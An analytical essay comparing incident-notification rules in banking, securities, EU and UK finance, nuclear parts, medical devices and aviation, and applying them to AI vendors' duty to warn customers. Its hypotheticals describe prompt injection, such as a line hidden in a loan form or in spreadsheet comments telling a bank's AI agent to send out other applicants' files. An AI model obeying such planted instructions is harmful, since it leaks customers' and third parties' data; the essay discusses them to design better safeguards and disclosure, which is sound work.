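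Who made the attempts matters more. The hospital supplier can question or remove a user of its own product, and OpenAI's safety identifiers already provide a way to tell the supplier which user it was, but the supplier can do nothing about a stranger's account. The supplier should also get prompt notice when one of its users tries to make the product reveal another patient's notes. Even if the attempt fails, the next might succeed, and the supplier can restrict which records the product can open.

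The choice of approach matters most for the campaign. Suppose attackers spend three weeks trying 40,000 stolen passwords on the accounts of the supplier's forty employees, and the vendor blocks every attempt. The vendor should tell the supplier individually, ideally within a day of spotting the pattern, because the supplier could then require new passwords, turn on a second login check and warn its staff about phishing. HHS's example produces that result, but a standing notice that simply lists "failed logins" would not, because the campaign would count as 40,000 routine events.

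New York's test could also miss this attack. The test is based on harm to the firm that makes the report, and an attack on one small customer is trivial for a large vendor. Blocking the attack also took no exceptional effort. If a contract borrows the test, reporting should depend on whether the attack could have seriously harmed the customer.

An attempted theft of model weights fits the 2017 guidance more clearly than it fits HIPAA. Suppose an intruder reaches the servers that hold a model and begins to copy it, but loses the connection when an engineer notices. This is almost exactly what the 2017 guidance describes, since the vendor would surely assign its most senior people to the incident. HIPAA's definition of an incident refers to "information", not only to patient information, so a literal reading covers the weights. But HHS's guidance for cloud companies concerns incidents involving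 customers' patient information, and a vendor could argue that servers holding only a model fall outside the agreement. Under the exclusion in the two addenda, customers would hear nothing about either an attempted or a successful theft.

Most customers could do little with news of a failed attack, and a detailed notice sent to thousands of businesses might reveal the method to other attackers before the vendor had fixed the weakness. A short entry in the next periodic summary would be enough for these customers. But customers whose prompts or login keys the intruder could have reached should get an individual notice within two or three days, even if the vendor believes the intruder took nothing, because they can replace a key in minutes and the vendor may be wrong.

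## Deadlines that suppliers owe to banks and investment firms

New York's regulation leaves each bank to decide how soon its suppliers must warn it. A US federal rule requires the suppliers themselves to notify banks. The SEC, the US securities regulator, expects investment firms to make sure their suppliers notify them within 72 hours. EU law leaves the supplier's deadline to the contract, and the UK can make a few important suppliers report to the firms they serve.

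Two hypothetical events show how well these rules would suit AI. Suppose a bank uses a vendor's model to read loan applications and screen payments for fraud. In the first event, the model goes down at 9 am on a Friday and comes back at 3 pm. In the second, a faulty update disables the model's prompt injection filter for three days. Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in a document to make a model do something its user did not ask for. The model still responds at its normal speed. During those three days, an applicant could have hidden a line in a loan form telling the bank's AI agent to send out other applicants' files, but the vendor has no evidence that anyone did.

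The bank would want to know about both events. It would notice the first by itself within minutes, because payments would pile up.

### The US bank rule: as soon as possible

The US federal rule, *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2021), has applied since 1 May 2022. It requires a supplier to notify each affected bank as soon as possible after determining that an incident has materially disrupted or degraded its services to that bank for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to do so. If the bank then decides that the incident is serious enough to report to its own regulator, it must do so within 36 hours of that decision.

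The agencies first proposed that suppliers give notice "immediately" if they believed in good faith that an incident "could" disrupt services for four hours. Some commenters liked the good-faith test because it allowed for honest mistakes. Others found it unclear, or complained that immediate notice left no time to work out what had happened. The agencies replaced "good faith", which they considered too subjective, with "determines", which gives a supplier time to examine an incident and judge how much it matters. They also replaced "could" with "reasonably likely to" because "could" covered too many speculative incidents.

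The duty to notify starts when the supplier determines that an incident meets the threshold, but the supplier has little room to delay that determination in an outage, because the bank can see the outage and both sides have logs of when it started. If a service went down at 9 am and stayed down, the supplier would have trouble explaining why it took until 5 pm to determine that the outage had lasted four hours.

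Some commenters wanted suppliers to have 36 or 72 hours to notify banks. The agencies replied that suppliers should not wait that long, and did not set a limit in hours. This seems right for outages, because a supplier that gave notice 36 hours after the start of a six-hour outage would reach the bank 30 hours after service returned.

The four-hour test depends partly on how long the vendor expects the outage to last. If a model goes down at 9:00 am and the vendor's engineers expect at 9:30 to fix it by 11:00, no notice is due yet. If the repair fails at 10:30 and they now expect the outage to last until mid-afternoon, the vendor must notify the bank as soon as possible, even though the model has been down for only 90 minutes. A vendor that kept expecting a repair within the hour could delay notice until 1:00 pm, when the outage reaches four hours.

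A bank that already knows about an outage still benefits from a notice. The agencies point out that a bank can know a service is down without knowing how far the problem extends, which it needs to know before deciding whether to report. With an AI model, the bank would also want to know whether attackers caused the failure and whether it can trust the answers it received just before it.

The supplier does not have to judge how serious the incident is for the bank. It could hardly do so, since it may not know whether the model screens payments or drafts newsletters. The bank has to report only if the incident has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to disrupt:

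- its services to a material portion of its customers;
- a business line whose failure would cost it a material amount of revenue, profit or value;
- operations whose failure would threaten US financial stability.

One outage at an AI vendor could therefore be reportable for one bank and trivial for another.

### A duty that does not depend on the contract

Several commenters argued that the rule was unnecessary because contracts already covered incident notices. The agencies agreed that many did, but wanted a consistent, enforceable duty, so a supplier must comply even if its contract has different terms. One commenter warned that small community banks might have little power to renegotiate their contracts. A small business that accepts an AI vendor's standard terms is in much the same position but has no such rule to rely on.

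The agencies also said they would generally not cite a bank for a violation because its supplier had failed to notify it.

The rule requires the supplier to notify a contact that the bank has chosen. If the bank never chose one, the supplier must notify the bank's chief executive and chief information officer, or two people with comparable jobs. The supplier has to notify only affected banks, because commenters warned that writing to every customer would cause confusion. The supplier doesn't need to send an incident notice for planned maintenance it announced beforehand, unless the maintenance goes beyond what it announced and meets the four-hour test.

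It is less certain that the rule covers AI vendors. It applies to services under the Bank Service Company Act, which lets regulators examine work that outside companies do for banks, mainly clerical, bookkeeping and similar tasks. A model that processes loan files or payments seems a reasonable fit, while one that helps staff write emails is more doubtful. Providing a model over the internet would not by itself take it outside the rule, because the method of delivery doesn't matter.

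The rule also applies only to the bank's direct suppliers. If the bank buys fraud-screening software from a company that rents the model from an AI vendor, the software company has to notify the bank. The AI vendor would not have to notify the bank under the rule unless the bank was also its customer.

### How many notices the agencies expected

The agencies estimated that banks would have about 150 reportable incidents a year, based on supervisory records and suspicious-activity reports from 2019 and 2020. They supervised roughly 5,000 banks and other deposit-taking institutions, plus their holding companies, so the estimate works out to about three incidents a year for every hundred institutions.

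The agencies' figure for suppliers was closer to a guess. They did not know how many companies the rule would cover, so they counted all 120,392 US firms whose main business was computer systems design and related services. They assumed that about 2% of these firms, or roughly 2,400, would have an incident each year that required notice to banks. They thought it unlikely that all these firms served banks, but one incident at a large supplier can lead to notices to hundreds of banks.

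The agencies estimated that each incident would take a supplier up to three hours of staff time, or $600 at a generous $200 an hour. That covers internal discussion and the notice itself, but not any help the supplier gives banks afterwards. The estimate is plausible because the rule prescribes no form and no detailed contents, and the agencies had seen automated notification systems that worked well.

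The OCC, which supervises national banks, later revised its share of the estimates. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (OCC, 2024), it expected 100 banks a year to report to it, up from 22 in the 2021 rule, while its figure for suppliers rose only from 802 to 832. These are estimates, not counts of actual notices.

### Why the bank rule misses the filter

The first event fits the US rule well if the bank's use of the model is a covered service. The second probably does not, for two reasons.

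The final rule defines an incident as an event that causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. The draft had also included potential harm, as well as violations of security policies and imminent threats of them, but the definition was narrowed after commenters objected that it would produce too many notices. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC said that a near miss counts only to the extent that it causes actual harm. If a model lost its filter, a bank could argue that the model had lost some of its integrity, but the vendor would reply that no one's data was affected.

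The other is the four-hour test. The filter was off for three days, which is long enough, but the incident must also have "materially disrupted or degraded" the service. If the contract describes the filter as part of the service, the bank can argue that it did. This is not a very strong argument, because the agencies wrote that the rule does not require notice of non-disruptive events, though they encouraged companies to share information about those voluntarily.

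It would not matter whether the failure was malicious or accidental. The agencies' examples of incidents that banks must report include failed system upgrades, so a faulty update that took the model offline could count just as an attack could.

The agencies had good reason to concentrate on disruption, since they wanted early warning of events that could shake confidence in a bank and lead depositors to withdraw their money. But the result is awkward for a bank that uses AI, because the vendor must report a disruption the bank would notice anyway and need not report a failure that only the vendor can see.

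### Regulation S-P: 72 hours, if the supplier agrees

Regulation S-P, the SEC's privacy rules, focuses on stolen information rather than outages. The SEC adopted amendments to it in May 2024. According to *Enhancements to Regulation S-P*, an SEC staff guide, the firms they cover include brokers, investment companies, registered investment advisers and transfer agents (which keep records of who owns securities).

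The SEC places the duty on investment firms rather than their suppliers. eCFR's *Procedures to safeguard customer information* requires a firm to have written policies "reasonably designed to ensure" that suppliers take appropriate measures to notify it as soon as possible, and no later than 72 hours after becoming aware of a security breach that gave someone unauthorised access to a customer information system the supplier maintains. The firm must then start its own incident response. It normally has to notify affected investors within 30 days of becoming aware that someone accessed, or probably accessed, their information. If the supplier uses all 72 hours and the firm all 30 days, investors learn of the breach 33 days after the supplier did.

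The SEC proposed requiring firms to sign written contracts with their suppliers but dropped this from the final rule, according to Jenner & Block's *The SEC Expands Its Cybersecurity Oversight by Adopting Regulation S-P Amendments*. A firm can still ask for a contractual promise. It can also rely on independent certifications or other reasonable assurances, as the lawyers Russ and Connors (2026) explain in *Regulation S-P Amendments*. They report that firms have struggled to get any assurance from larger suppliers, which have no obligation and little incentive to agree. SEC staff acknowledged the difficulty, but the SEC had issued no further guidance by May 2026.

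An investment adviser that buys Claude directly is in a fairly good position on the 72-hour limit, because Anthropic's contract has a 48-hour notice clause. OpenAI's addendum doesn't specify a number of hours, so an adviser that buys from OpenAI would need to negotiate a clause or get other evidence that OpenAI will meet the limit.

Many advisers will use AI through another company's product, such as an app that summarises client meetings. The regulation defines a service provider as a company that gets access to customer information by providing services "directly" to the firm, which covers the app's maker but not the AI vendor behind it. If the vendor and the app's maker each took 72 hours to pass on a warning, the adviser would receive it after six days, and its policies might still satisfy the SEC.

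### The industry's objections to 72 hours

SIFMA (2025), a trade association for brokers and asset managers, and eight other industry groups told the SEC that the 72-hour limit was "an unreasonably specific standard" for such a wide variety of suppliers. They wanted suppliers to give notice without unreasonable delay after a reasonable investigation instead. They also asked the SEC to require notice only when an intruder reached customer information itself, not just a system that held it, and to exclude encrypted data if the intruder had no key.

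The requested exception for encryption is reasonable because US state breach laws already include it. The new wording for the deadline would be bad for customers, because a supplier could investigate for weeks before its duty began and the firm would have no fixed deadline to enforce. Limiting notice to cases where someone reached the information would cause a similar delay, because investigators often learn which system an intruder entered well before they learn which files the intruder opened.

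But the groups had a fair complaint, which their letter only partly expresses. The SEC holds an investment firm responsible for getting a promise from its supplier that the firm may be too small to obtain. The federal banking agencies avoided this problem by placing the duty on the supplier. Their approach would also be a better way to regulate AI vendors, because few of those vendors' customers are large enough to negotiate.

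The groups also asked for another year to comply but did not get it. Larger firms, including advisers that manage $1.5 billion or more, had to comply by 3 December 2025, and smaller firms by 3 June 2026. The 72-hour clause was still in the regulation on 16 June 2026. Mondaq's *SEC Reg S-P Sweep Exams* relays industry reports that SEC examiners have since begun asking advisers for documents, including supplier agreements, risk assessments and complete lists of suppliers. An adviser whose AI vendor refused to promise notice within 72 hours should therefore keep a record that it asked.

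Regulation S-P would not require notice of either hypothetical event. The outage would not give anyone access. The filter failure could let someone gain access, but the duty begins only once someone has gained it. Even a successful attack might not trigger the duty. For example, if a hidden instruction made an adviser's agent email client files from the adviser's own computers, nobody would have gained access to a system that the AI vendor maintained.

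The regulation is also a model for contracts that let the police delay a misuse notice for a limited time. A firm can postpone telling investors only if the US Attorney General determines in writing that the notice would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, a second up to 30 more, and a final one, for extraordinary national security cases, up to 60 more. Any longer delay needs separate approval from the SEC. SIFMA and the other groups wanted to remove the maximum and let more agencies ask for delays.

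### The EU's limits of four and 24 hours

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. It has applied since 17 January 2025, according to IR-OS's *DORA*. Its deadlines apply to financial firms' reports to their regulators, but they determine how quickly a firm needs information from its suppliers.

A firm must report any incident that counts as "major" under a separate regulation, 2024/1772. The incident must affect critical services, such as those that support the firm's critical or important functions, and must normally also meet at least two of the following six tests.

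| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparties and transactions | For example, more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical or important function |
| Geographical spread | Two or more member states |
| Economic impact | More than €100,000 in costs and losses |
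| Data losses | Harm to data that affects the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet legal requirements |
| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints from clients |

If an intruder gets into the firm's systems and could cause data losses, the incident counts as major without a second test.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the time limits. The first report is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of it. If the firm classifies the incident after those 24 hours have passed, the report is due within four hours of classification. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first, even if nothing has changed, and a final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate one.

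Suppose a US bank and an EU bank both use the model that fails on Friday 5 March 2027, and each decides at 11 am that the incident is serious enough to report. The EU bank could decide this at 11 am because downtime has by then reached two hours and is continuing, and more than 10% of its clients cannot make payments.

| Time | What happens | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 9 am | The model stops answering, and both banks notice | Nothing yet |
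| Friday, 10:30 am | The vendor determines that the outage will probably last more than four hours | Notice to the US bank as soon as possible |
| Friday, 11 am | Both banks decide that they must report | Nothing yet |
| Friday, 3 pm | The model comes back | First report from the EU bank |
| Saturday, 11 pm | 36 hours have passed since the US bank's decision | Report from the US bank |
| Monday, 3 pm | 72 hours have passed since the EU bank's first report | Intermediate report from the EU bank |
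| Thursday 8 April | A month has passed since the intermediate report | Final report from the EU bank |

If a deadline falls on a weekend, some smaller EU financial firms may wait until noon on the next working day to report, but banks cannot delay their first two reports this way.

The bank can write most of the first report without the vendor's help, since it has to give the cause only if that is available. The Commission kept this report short so that firms could concentrate on the incident. The intermediate report must state the type of incident and, where applicable, the attackers' techniques, and the final report must give the root cause. The AI vendor may be the only party that has this information. The bank therefore needs a second message from the vendor by Monday morning and a full explanation before the end of March, and its contract should set these deadlines as periods of time.

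Article 30 of DORA regulates contracts between financial firms and their suppliers of technology services. It requires suppliers to help the firm when an incident affects the service, either free of charge or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set notice periods and reporting duties for any development that might materially affect the supplier's ability to meet the agreed service levels. DORA does not set a deadline in hours.

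The filter failure would not be a major incident, because it caused no downtime, no known losses and no break-in. DORA also lets a firm voluntarily notify its regulator of a significant cyber threat, and the form for this suits near misses. The firm describes the threat, its response, and which tests for a major incident would have been met "if the cyber threat had materialised". An AI vendor could use the same format to explain a failed filter to its customers. But the bank can't voluntarily report a filter failure unless the vendor has told it about the failure.

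### Designated suppliers in the UK

The UK regulates some suppliers directly. Under rules in force since January 2025, a supplier that the Treasury has designated as a "critical third party" must report serious incidents to both the financial regulators and the firms it serves, through an initial report, updates and a final report. As under the US bank rule, the duty to warn customers is set by regulation, so customers don't have to negotiate for it or rely on the supplier's goodwill.

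The UK definition of an incident is wider than the US one. It includes serious disruption of a service, so a six-hour model outage could qualify if enough financial firms depended on the model. It also includes events at the supplier that may seriously harm the confidentiality or integrity of firms' data, so the UK rules are the only ones of the four sets that might cover the filter failure even if no contract did. The vendor would still have to conclude that the missing filter had put data it held for firms at serious risk. The rule might not apply if the danger was only to files on the bank's own computers.

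The duty covers only designated suppliers, and by January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any. Before relying on this duty, a UK bank should check whether the current list includes its AI vendor or its cloud platform.

### Treating a safeguard as part of the service

| Rule | Who decides the supplier's duty | Six-hour outage | Three-day filter failure |
|---|---|---|---|
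| US bank rule | Banking regulators | Notice as soon as possible, if the service is covered | Probably no notice |
| Regulation S-P | The firm and the supplier, by agreement | No notice | No notice |
| DORA | The contract, within limits set by law | Notice as the contract provides | Notice only if the contract covers it |
| UK regime | Financial regulators, for designated suppliers | Notice if the disruption is serious | Possibly notice, if firms' data is at serious risk |

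A customer could close part of this gap by adding the filter to the agreed service levels. These usually promise that a service will be available for a certain share of the month, but they could also promise that named safeguards will run on the customer's traffic. If an EU bank used the model for a critical function, the vendor would then have to report a failed filter under the contract terms that DORA requires, because the failure would affect the agreed service levels. The same promise would strengthen a US bank's argument that the vendor's service was "degraded", though a regulator might not accept it.

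The four-hour test could work quite well for frontier AI vendors. A vendor would notify customers as soon as possible after determining that a safeguard had been off for four hours, or was likely to be. It would not have to show that anyone had exploited the gap, and engineers can usually tell from their records when a filter was running.

A threshold is harder to set for a filter that weakens but keeps running. No filter catches every attack, so customers do not need a notice if one that used to catch 95 of every 100 test attacks now catches 93, but they do if it catches only 60. The contract would have to name a figure, and the vendor would have to run the same tests regularly, perhaps every day. Otherwise, a filter could stay weak for months before anyone determined that it had weakened.

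To avoid helping attackers while the filter is down, the vendor could at first just advise customers to stop their agents from sending files outside the company, and explain why once the filter works again.

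## Reporting defects and near misses in nuclear power, medical devices and aviation

Most of the financial rules would not require a vendor to report a failed filter if nobody had lost data or service. Three US safety systems collect reports at that earlier stage. Suppliers of nuclear parts must evaluate possible defects and report the dangerous ones. Makers of medical devices must report malfunctions that could hurt someone if they happened again. Pilots and other aviation workers can report their own mistakes in confidence. Most of these reports go to the government, but the nuclear rule also includes a duty to warn customers, which would suit AI vendors well.

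### Nuclear parts: 60 days to evaluate a defect

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors and enforces Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 21), which dates from the 1970s. According to eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), Part 21 covers suppliers of "basic components". In a power plant, these are the parts and related services that keep the reactor's coolant system intact, shut the reactor down safely, or prevent or limit accidents that could expose people outside the plant to radiation.

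A "deviation" is a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract. A deviation in a delivered part becomes a "defect" if an evaluation finds that it could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a major reduction in the protection of the public. For example, if a contract requires a valve to close within three seconds and one batch takes four, the delay is a deviation. It is also a defect if the evaluation finds that the extra second could create such a hazard in an accident, even if no valve has failed in use.

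The supplier then has three steps to complete:

1. It must evaluate the deviation within 60 days of discovering it. If it can't finish in time, it must send the NRC a written interim report by the same date, describing the deviation and saying when the evaluation will end.
2. If it finds a defect, it must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days of completing the evaluation.
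3. That person must notify the NRC within two days of receiving the information, and in writing within 30 days.

A supplier that discovered the slow valves on Monday 1 March 2027 and took the full time allowed for each step would finish its evaluation on 30 April, inform the officer on 7 May and notify the NRC on 9 May. Ten weeks may be tolerable for a part that stays in a plant for decades, but an AI vendor might have replaced the model by then.

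The officer has a personal duty to give notice, and one who "knowingly and consciously" fails to do so can face a civil penalty. But the definition of "discovery" is weak. Discovery occurs when the supplier completes the documents that first identify the deviation, so it can gain time by leaving them unfinished, as it can with a determination clock.

### When the supplier cannot judge the danger

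The valve maker may not know which pipe the plant fitted the valve to, and so can't tell whether the extra second matters. Under Part 21, a supplier that determines it can't evaluate a deviation must inform the purchasers or affected plants within five working days, so that they can evaluate it themselves. Otherwise the supplier reports to the NRC, although its written report must include any advice it has given or will give to purchasers.

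An AI vendor is usually in the valve maker's position. Its tests can show that a filter misses some hidden instructions, but not whether a customer uses the model to draft newsletters or move money. Investigating longer would not help much, because the missing facts are in the customer's systems. EU data protection regulators reason similarly when they tell processors to report a breach without first assessing the risk to individuals. Part 21 extends the idea to flaws that have not yet harmed anyone.

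But the supplier judges its own ability to evaluate a flaw, and the five days start only when it decides that it can't. An overconfident vendor could spend 60 days estimating the danger to businesses whose work it doesn't understand. A contract could prevent this by treating the vendor as unable to evaluate any use that the customer has not described to it, so that the five days start when the vendor finds the flaw.

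Suppliers must also keep a record of their purchasers for ten years after delivery, and their written reports must give the number and location of the defective parts. An AI vendor that sells through a cloud platform may not have a list of the businesses using its model, so it would need the platform to keep one or to forward the warning.

Part 21 is harder to copy in two other respects. If an AI contract does not state what a filter must do, a weak filter does not depart from any requirement, so the contract needs some standard of performance before this kind of duty can work. The rule also exempts suppliers of "commercial grade items", goods not designed specifically as nuclear safety parts. Whoever tests and accepts such an item for use in a plant takes over the duty to evaluate and report.

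An AI version of the rule should keep the reporting duty with the model's vendor. A literal copy might exempt the vendor and pass the duty to the hospital's software supplier, because a general-purpose model sold to all kinds of business looks like a commercial grade item. But for power plants, the exemption does not cover goods whose important characteristics the buyer cannot verify without inspections during manufacture. Frontier models fit that description fairly well, since customers can test a model's answers but cannot inspect its training or the vendor's filters.

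### Medical devices: assume that it will happen again

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets separate reporting rules for medical device manufacturers, importers and the hospitals that use the devices. The time limits below come from FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* and run from when the reporter becomes aware of the event.

| Who reports | Event | Recipient | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
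| Manufacturer | Emergency that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or an event the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Reportable malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
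| Hospital or similar facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

A medical device manufacturer must report a malfunction if a repeat would be "likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury" (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). Suppose a nurse notices an infusion pump running at ten times the set rate and disconnects it before the patient is harmed. The manufacturer must still report the malfunction, because another nurse might not notice it in time.

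FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), explains how to apply the test. The FDA presumes that a malfunction will recur, so the manufacturer only has to judge whether a recurrence would carry more than a "remote" chance of death or serious injury. A fault that a technician can correct during routine maintenance may still be reportable.

The risk from a fault is the probability that it happens again multiplied by the probability of serious harm if it does. The FDA presumes that the fault will happen again, which sets the first probability to one. An AI vendor that says it knows of no exploitation is arguing about the first probability. If a contract used a similar test, that argument would not excuse the vendor from telling customers, and the vendor would have to consider what an attacker could do with the flaw.

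Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the FDA presumes that it could do so again. The maker must keep reporting malfunctions of that kind until two years have passed without another death or serious injury, or until it has good data showing that the chance of another is remote. The test also covers "similar" devices from the same maker. Under a similar rule, an AI vendor that found a flaw in one version of a model would have to consider customers using closely related versions.

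The FDA's rules are clearer than the AI vendors' contracts about whose awareness counts. For 30-day reports, a manufacturer generally becomes aware when any employee does. For emergencies, it becomes aware when certain managers or staff who handle adverse events do, even if they have only noticed a trend in the data. A similar clause would have settled much of the uncertainty about when OpenAI became aware of its agents' behaviour.

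Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, though they may choose to, so the manufacturer may not learn of near misses that only nurses saw. AI vendors have the same problem when a customer's staff catch an agent's mistake. A customer that wants warnings from its vendor should therefore expect to report its own near misses in return.

### Late, undated and miscounted reports

Reporting deadlines for medical devices have been only partly effective. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% on time and 13.6% late. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

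About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, and two-thirds of these arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The headline figure of more than 1.2 million late reports in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* is misleading because it includes about 685,000 undated reports, some of which may have been on time.

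Based on BMJ Group's totals, manufacturers were demonstrably late with 14% of malfunction reports, 13% of injury reports and 7% of death reports. That is discouraging for a system meant to catch dangers before they cause harm. But three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the problem may lie more with a few companies than with the deadline. The researchers could not establish why reports were late or whether the delays hurt patients.

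In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Zoll Medical, which makes ventilators and defibrillators. Fierce Biotech's *FDA warning slams Zoll Medical with multiple quality control and reporting violations* (2026) says that Zoll learned of a ventilator malfunction near an MRI scanner on 20 June 2024. The FDA received Zoll's report on 10 March 2025, almost eight months after the deadline.

The letter also criticised Zoll's assessment of the underlying problem, which rated the danger as life-threatening but the likelihood of a hazardous event as "remote". Zoll had counted 27 complaints, but inspectors found 50. A threshold that depends on whether a hazardous event is "remote" works only if the company counts complaints properly, and outsiders may need an inspection to check the count.

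Summary reports can also be late or inaccurate. Some device manufacturers may combine similar events into one report, much as an AI vendor might send customers a monthly total of blocked attacks. A BMJ study of 6,308 such reports, described in HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026), found that 55% missed the 30-day deadline. Manufacturers' mistakes in filling in the forms left 11,902 events out of the count, and 57% of the reports identified no problem with the device or its use.

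Contracts should require each notice to state when the vendor found the problem and how many events it covers, because without those details a customer cannot check whether the vendor met its deadline.

The device data also contains few reports of faults in standalone software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports under the relevant product codes from 2015 to 2019, among 5.1 million for all devices. The count excludes software built into other equipment, and it can't show whether standalone software rarely fails or people rarely recognise its failures.

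### Aviation: reporting to someone who cannot punish

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has no threshold of harm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) policy *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) lets pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else report an actual or potential safety problem. The FAA regulates US aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their certificates, which would discourage many from reporting their own mistakes to it. In 1975, it therefore arranged for NASA to collect and analyse the reports.

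NASA is not fully independent of the FAA, which funds the system. But the FAA promises not to ask for the reports, and NASA promises not to release anything that could identify the people involved. NASA date-stamps the strip of each form that identifies the reporter and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It then deletes other details that could identify the reporter or anyone named. NASA passes urgent information to the FAA and other interested parties after removing the identities. In 2021, the FAA said that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management.

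Reporting can also protect someone who broke a rule. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend a certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person lacked qualifications or competence;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

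The ten days run from the violation or from when the person became aware of it or should have. An earlier version of the FAA's policy counted only from the flight itself, according to *Time to file a NASA report*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. Under that version, a pilot who learned two weeks after landing that they had strayed into restricted airspace would already have lost the protection. The change is probably fairer, since people can't report a mistake they don't know about.

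ASRS does not protect reports of accidents or crimes. NASA forwards these with the names attached, sending accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, and crime reports to the FAA and the Justice Department. The Linux Foundation cites ASRS as a model for the draft AI exchange, but describes it as a system for analysing and responding to "flight accidents", which its protection does not cover. An AI agent's successful break-in seems closer to an accident than to a near miss, so the aviation example gives limited support for keeping such cases confidential.

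ASRS also protects individuals, whereas the draft exchange would take reports from companies. An engineer who leaves a filter switched off may fear being fired, much as a pilot may fear losing a certificate. An AI vendor could copy this protection by promising not to discipline employees who report an honest mistake within ten days. Customers would benefit indirectly, since the vendor cannot warn them about mistakes its staff have hidden.

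The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received well over a million reports since the 1970s, but the count doesn't measure how often problems occur. Reporting is voluntary, several people may describe the same event, and people who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report because filing can protect them from it. If people reported 10% of 1,000 near misses one year and 40% of 500 the next, reports would double from 100 to 200 even though near misses had halved.

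A customer comparing two AI vendors should not assume that the one reporting fewer near misses is safer, because it may just have fewer people looking for them. Voluntary reports are much more useful for explaining how something went wrong, because the person who made the mistake can describe what they saw and believed at the time.

### One flaw and 500 customers

Suppose an AI vendor's testers discover on Monday 1 March 2027 that its filter against hidden instructions does not read spreadsheet comments. The vendor finds no sign in its records that anyone has exploited the flaw, and it expects the repair to take three weeks.

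Of the model's 500 customers, 380 use it only to draft text, 100 let it read files from strangers and send emails, and 20 use it in software that changes patients' prescriptions. The vendor does not know how each customer uses it. None of the three reporting systems would govern this case, but their thresholds can be applied by analogy.

| | Nuclear parts | Medical devices | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
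| Question | Could the flaw create a substantial hazard if it stayed uncorrected? | Would exploitation be likely to cause death or serious injury? | Does someone see an actual or potential safety problem? |
| Result | The vendor cannot tell for most customers | Yes for the 20 that change prescriptions, probably no for the rest | Yes |
| Timing | Customers hear by 8 March if the vendor decides at once that it cannot evaluate the flaw | Report by 31 March, or by 8 March if it needs urgent action to protect public health | No duty, but an employee at fault would have to report by 11 March for protection |
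| Who hears first | All 500 customers | The regulator | A neutral body |

The nuclear approach serves these customers best because it gets information to the people who know what the model does. The device test would then help each customer decide what to do. A hospital supplier that asks what would happen if someone exploited the flaw would probably stop the software from changing prescriptions without a doctor's approval, while a business that drafts newsletters could carry on. But the threshold of death or serious injury is too high for general use, because it would exclude an attack that copied the files of all 100 customers in the middle group. A contract could instead set the threshold at serious harm to the customer or to people whose data the customer holds.

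The case also shows why the FDA's presumption is useful. A vendor could call the same risk remote or substantial depending on how many customers it considered together. If each of the 500 customers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attacked through the flaw before the repair, and those chances were independent, the probability that at least one was attacked would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Real attacks would not be independent, since someone who found the flaw would probably try it on several customers.

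### Telling customers about a flaw that still works

Unlike a warning about a slow valve, a warning about spreadsheet comments can make the problem worse, because attackers who see it learn where to hide their instructions. If each of the 500 customers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. At 1 in 100, it would be more than 99%.

Whether to keep a flaw secret depends mainly on how soon attackers would find it themselves. The vendor cannot know this, but outsiders can test the same model its staff tested, so it should not assume it has long. Having no record of an attack is also weak evidence that none has occurred, because an attacker's instructions would arrive in customers' files and the damage could happen in customers' systems, where the vendor cannot see it.

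How long a repair takes also matters. A valve maker has to wait for each plant to replace its valves, but an AI vendor can usually repair a filter on its own servers for everyone at once. The vendor can reasonably fix the flaw before telling customers if the repair takes two days, but not if it takes three weeks, which is too long to leave them unprotected.

In the example, the vendor could send all 500 customers a limited warning by 8 March, asking them to require human approval before the model sends files or changes records. That precaution works against many kinds of attack, so asking for it would not reveal that spreadsheets are involved. Some customers will ignore an unexplained request, and others will lose money by slowing their work for a danger that may not affect them. The vendor could give more detail in confidence to customers that have told it about a dangerous use, such as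 the 20 that change prescriptions. The details are much less likely to leak if the vendor tells 20 businesses instead of 500.

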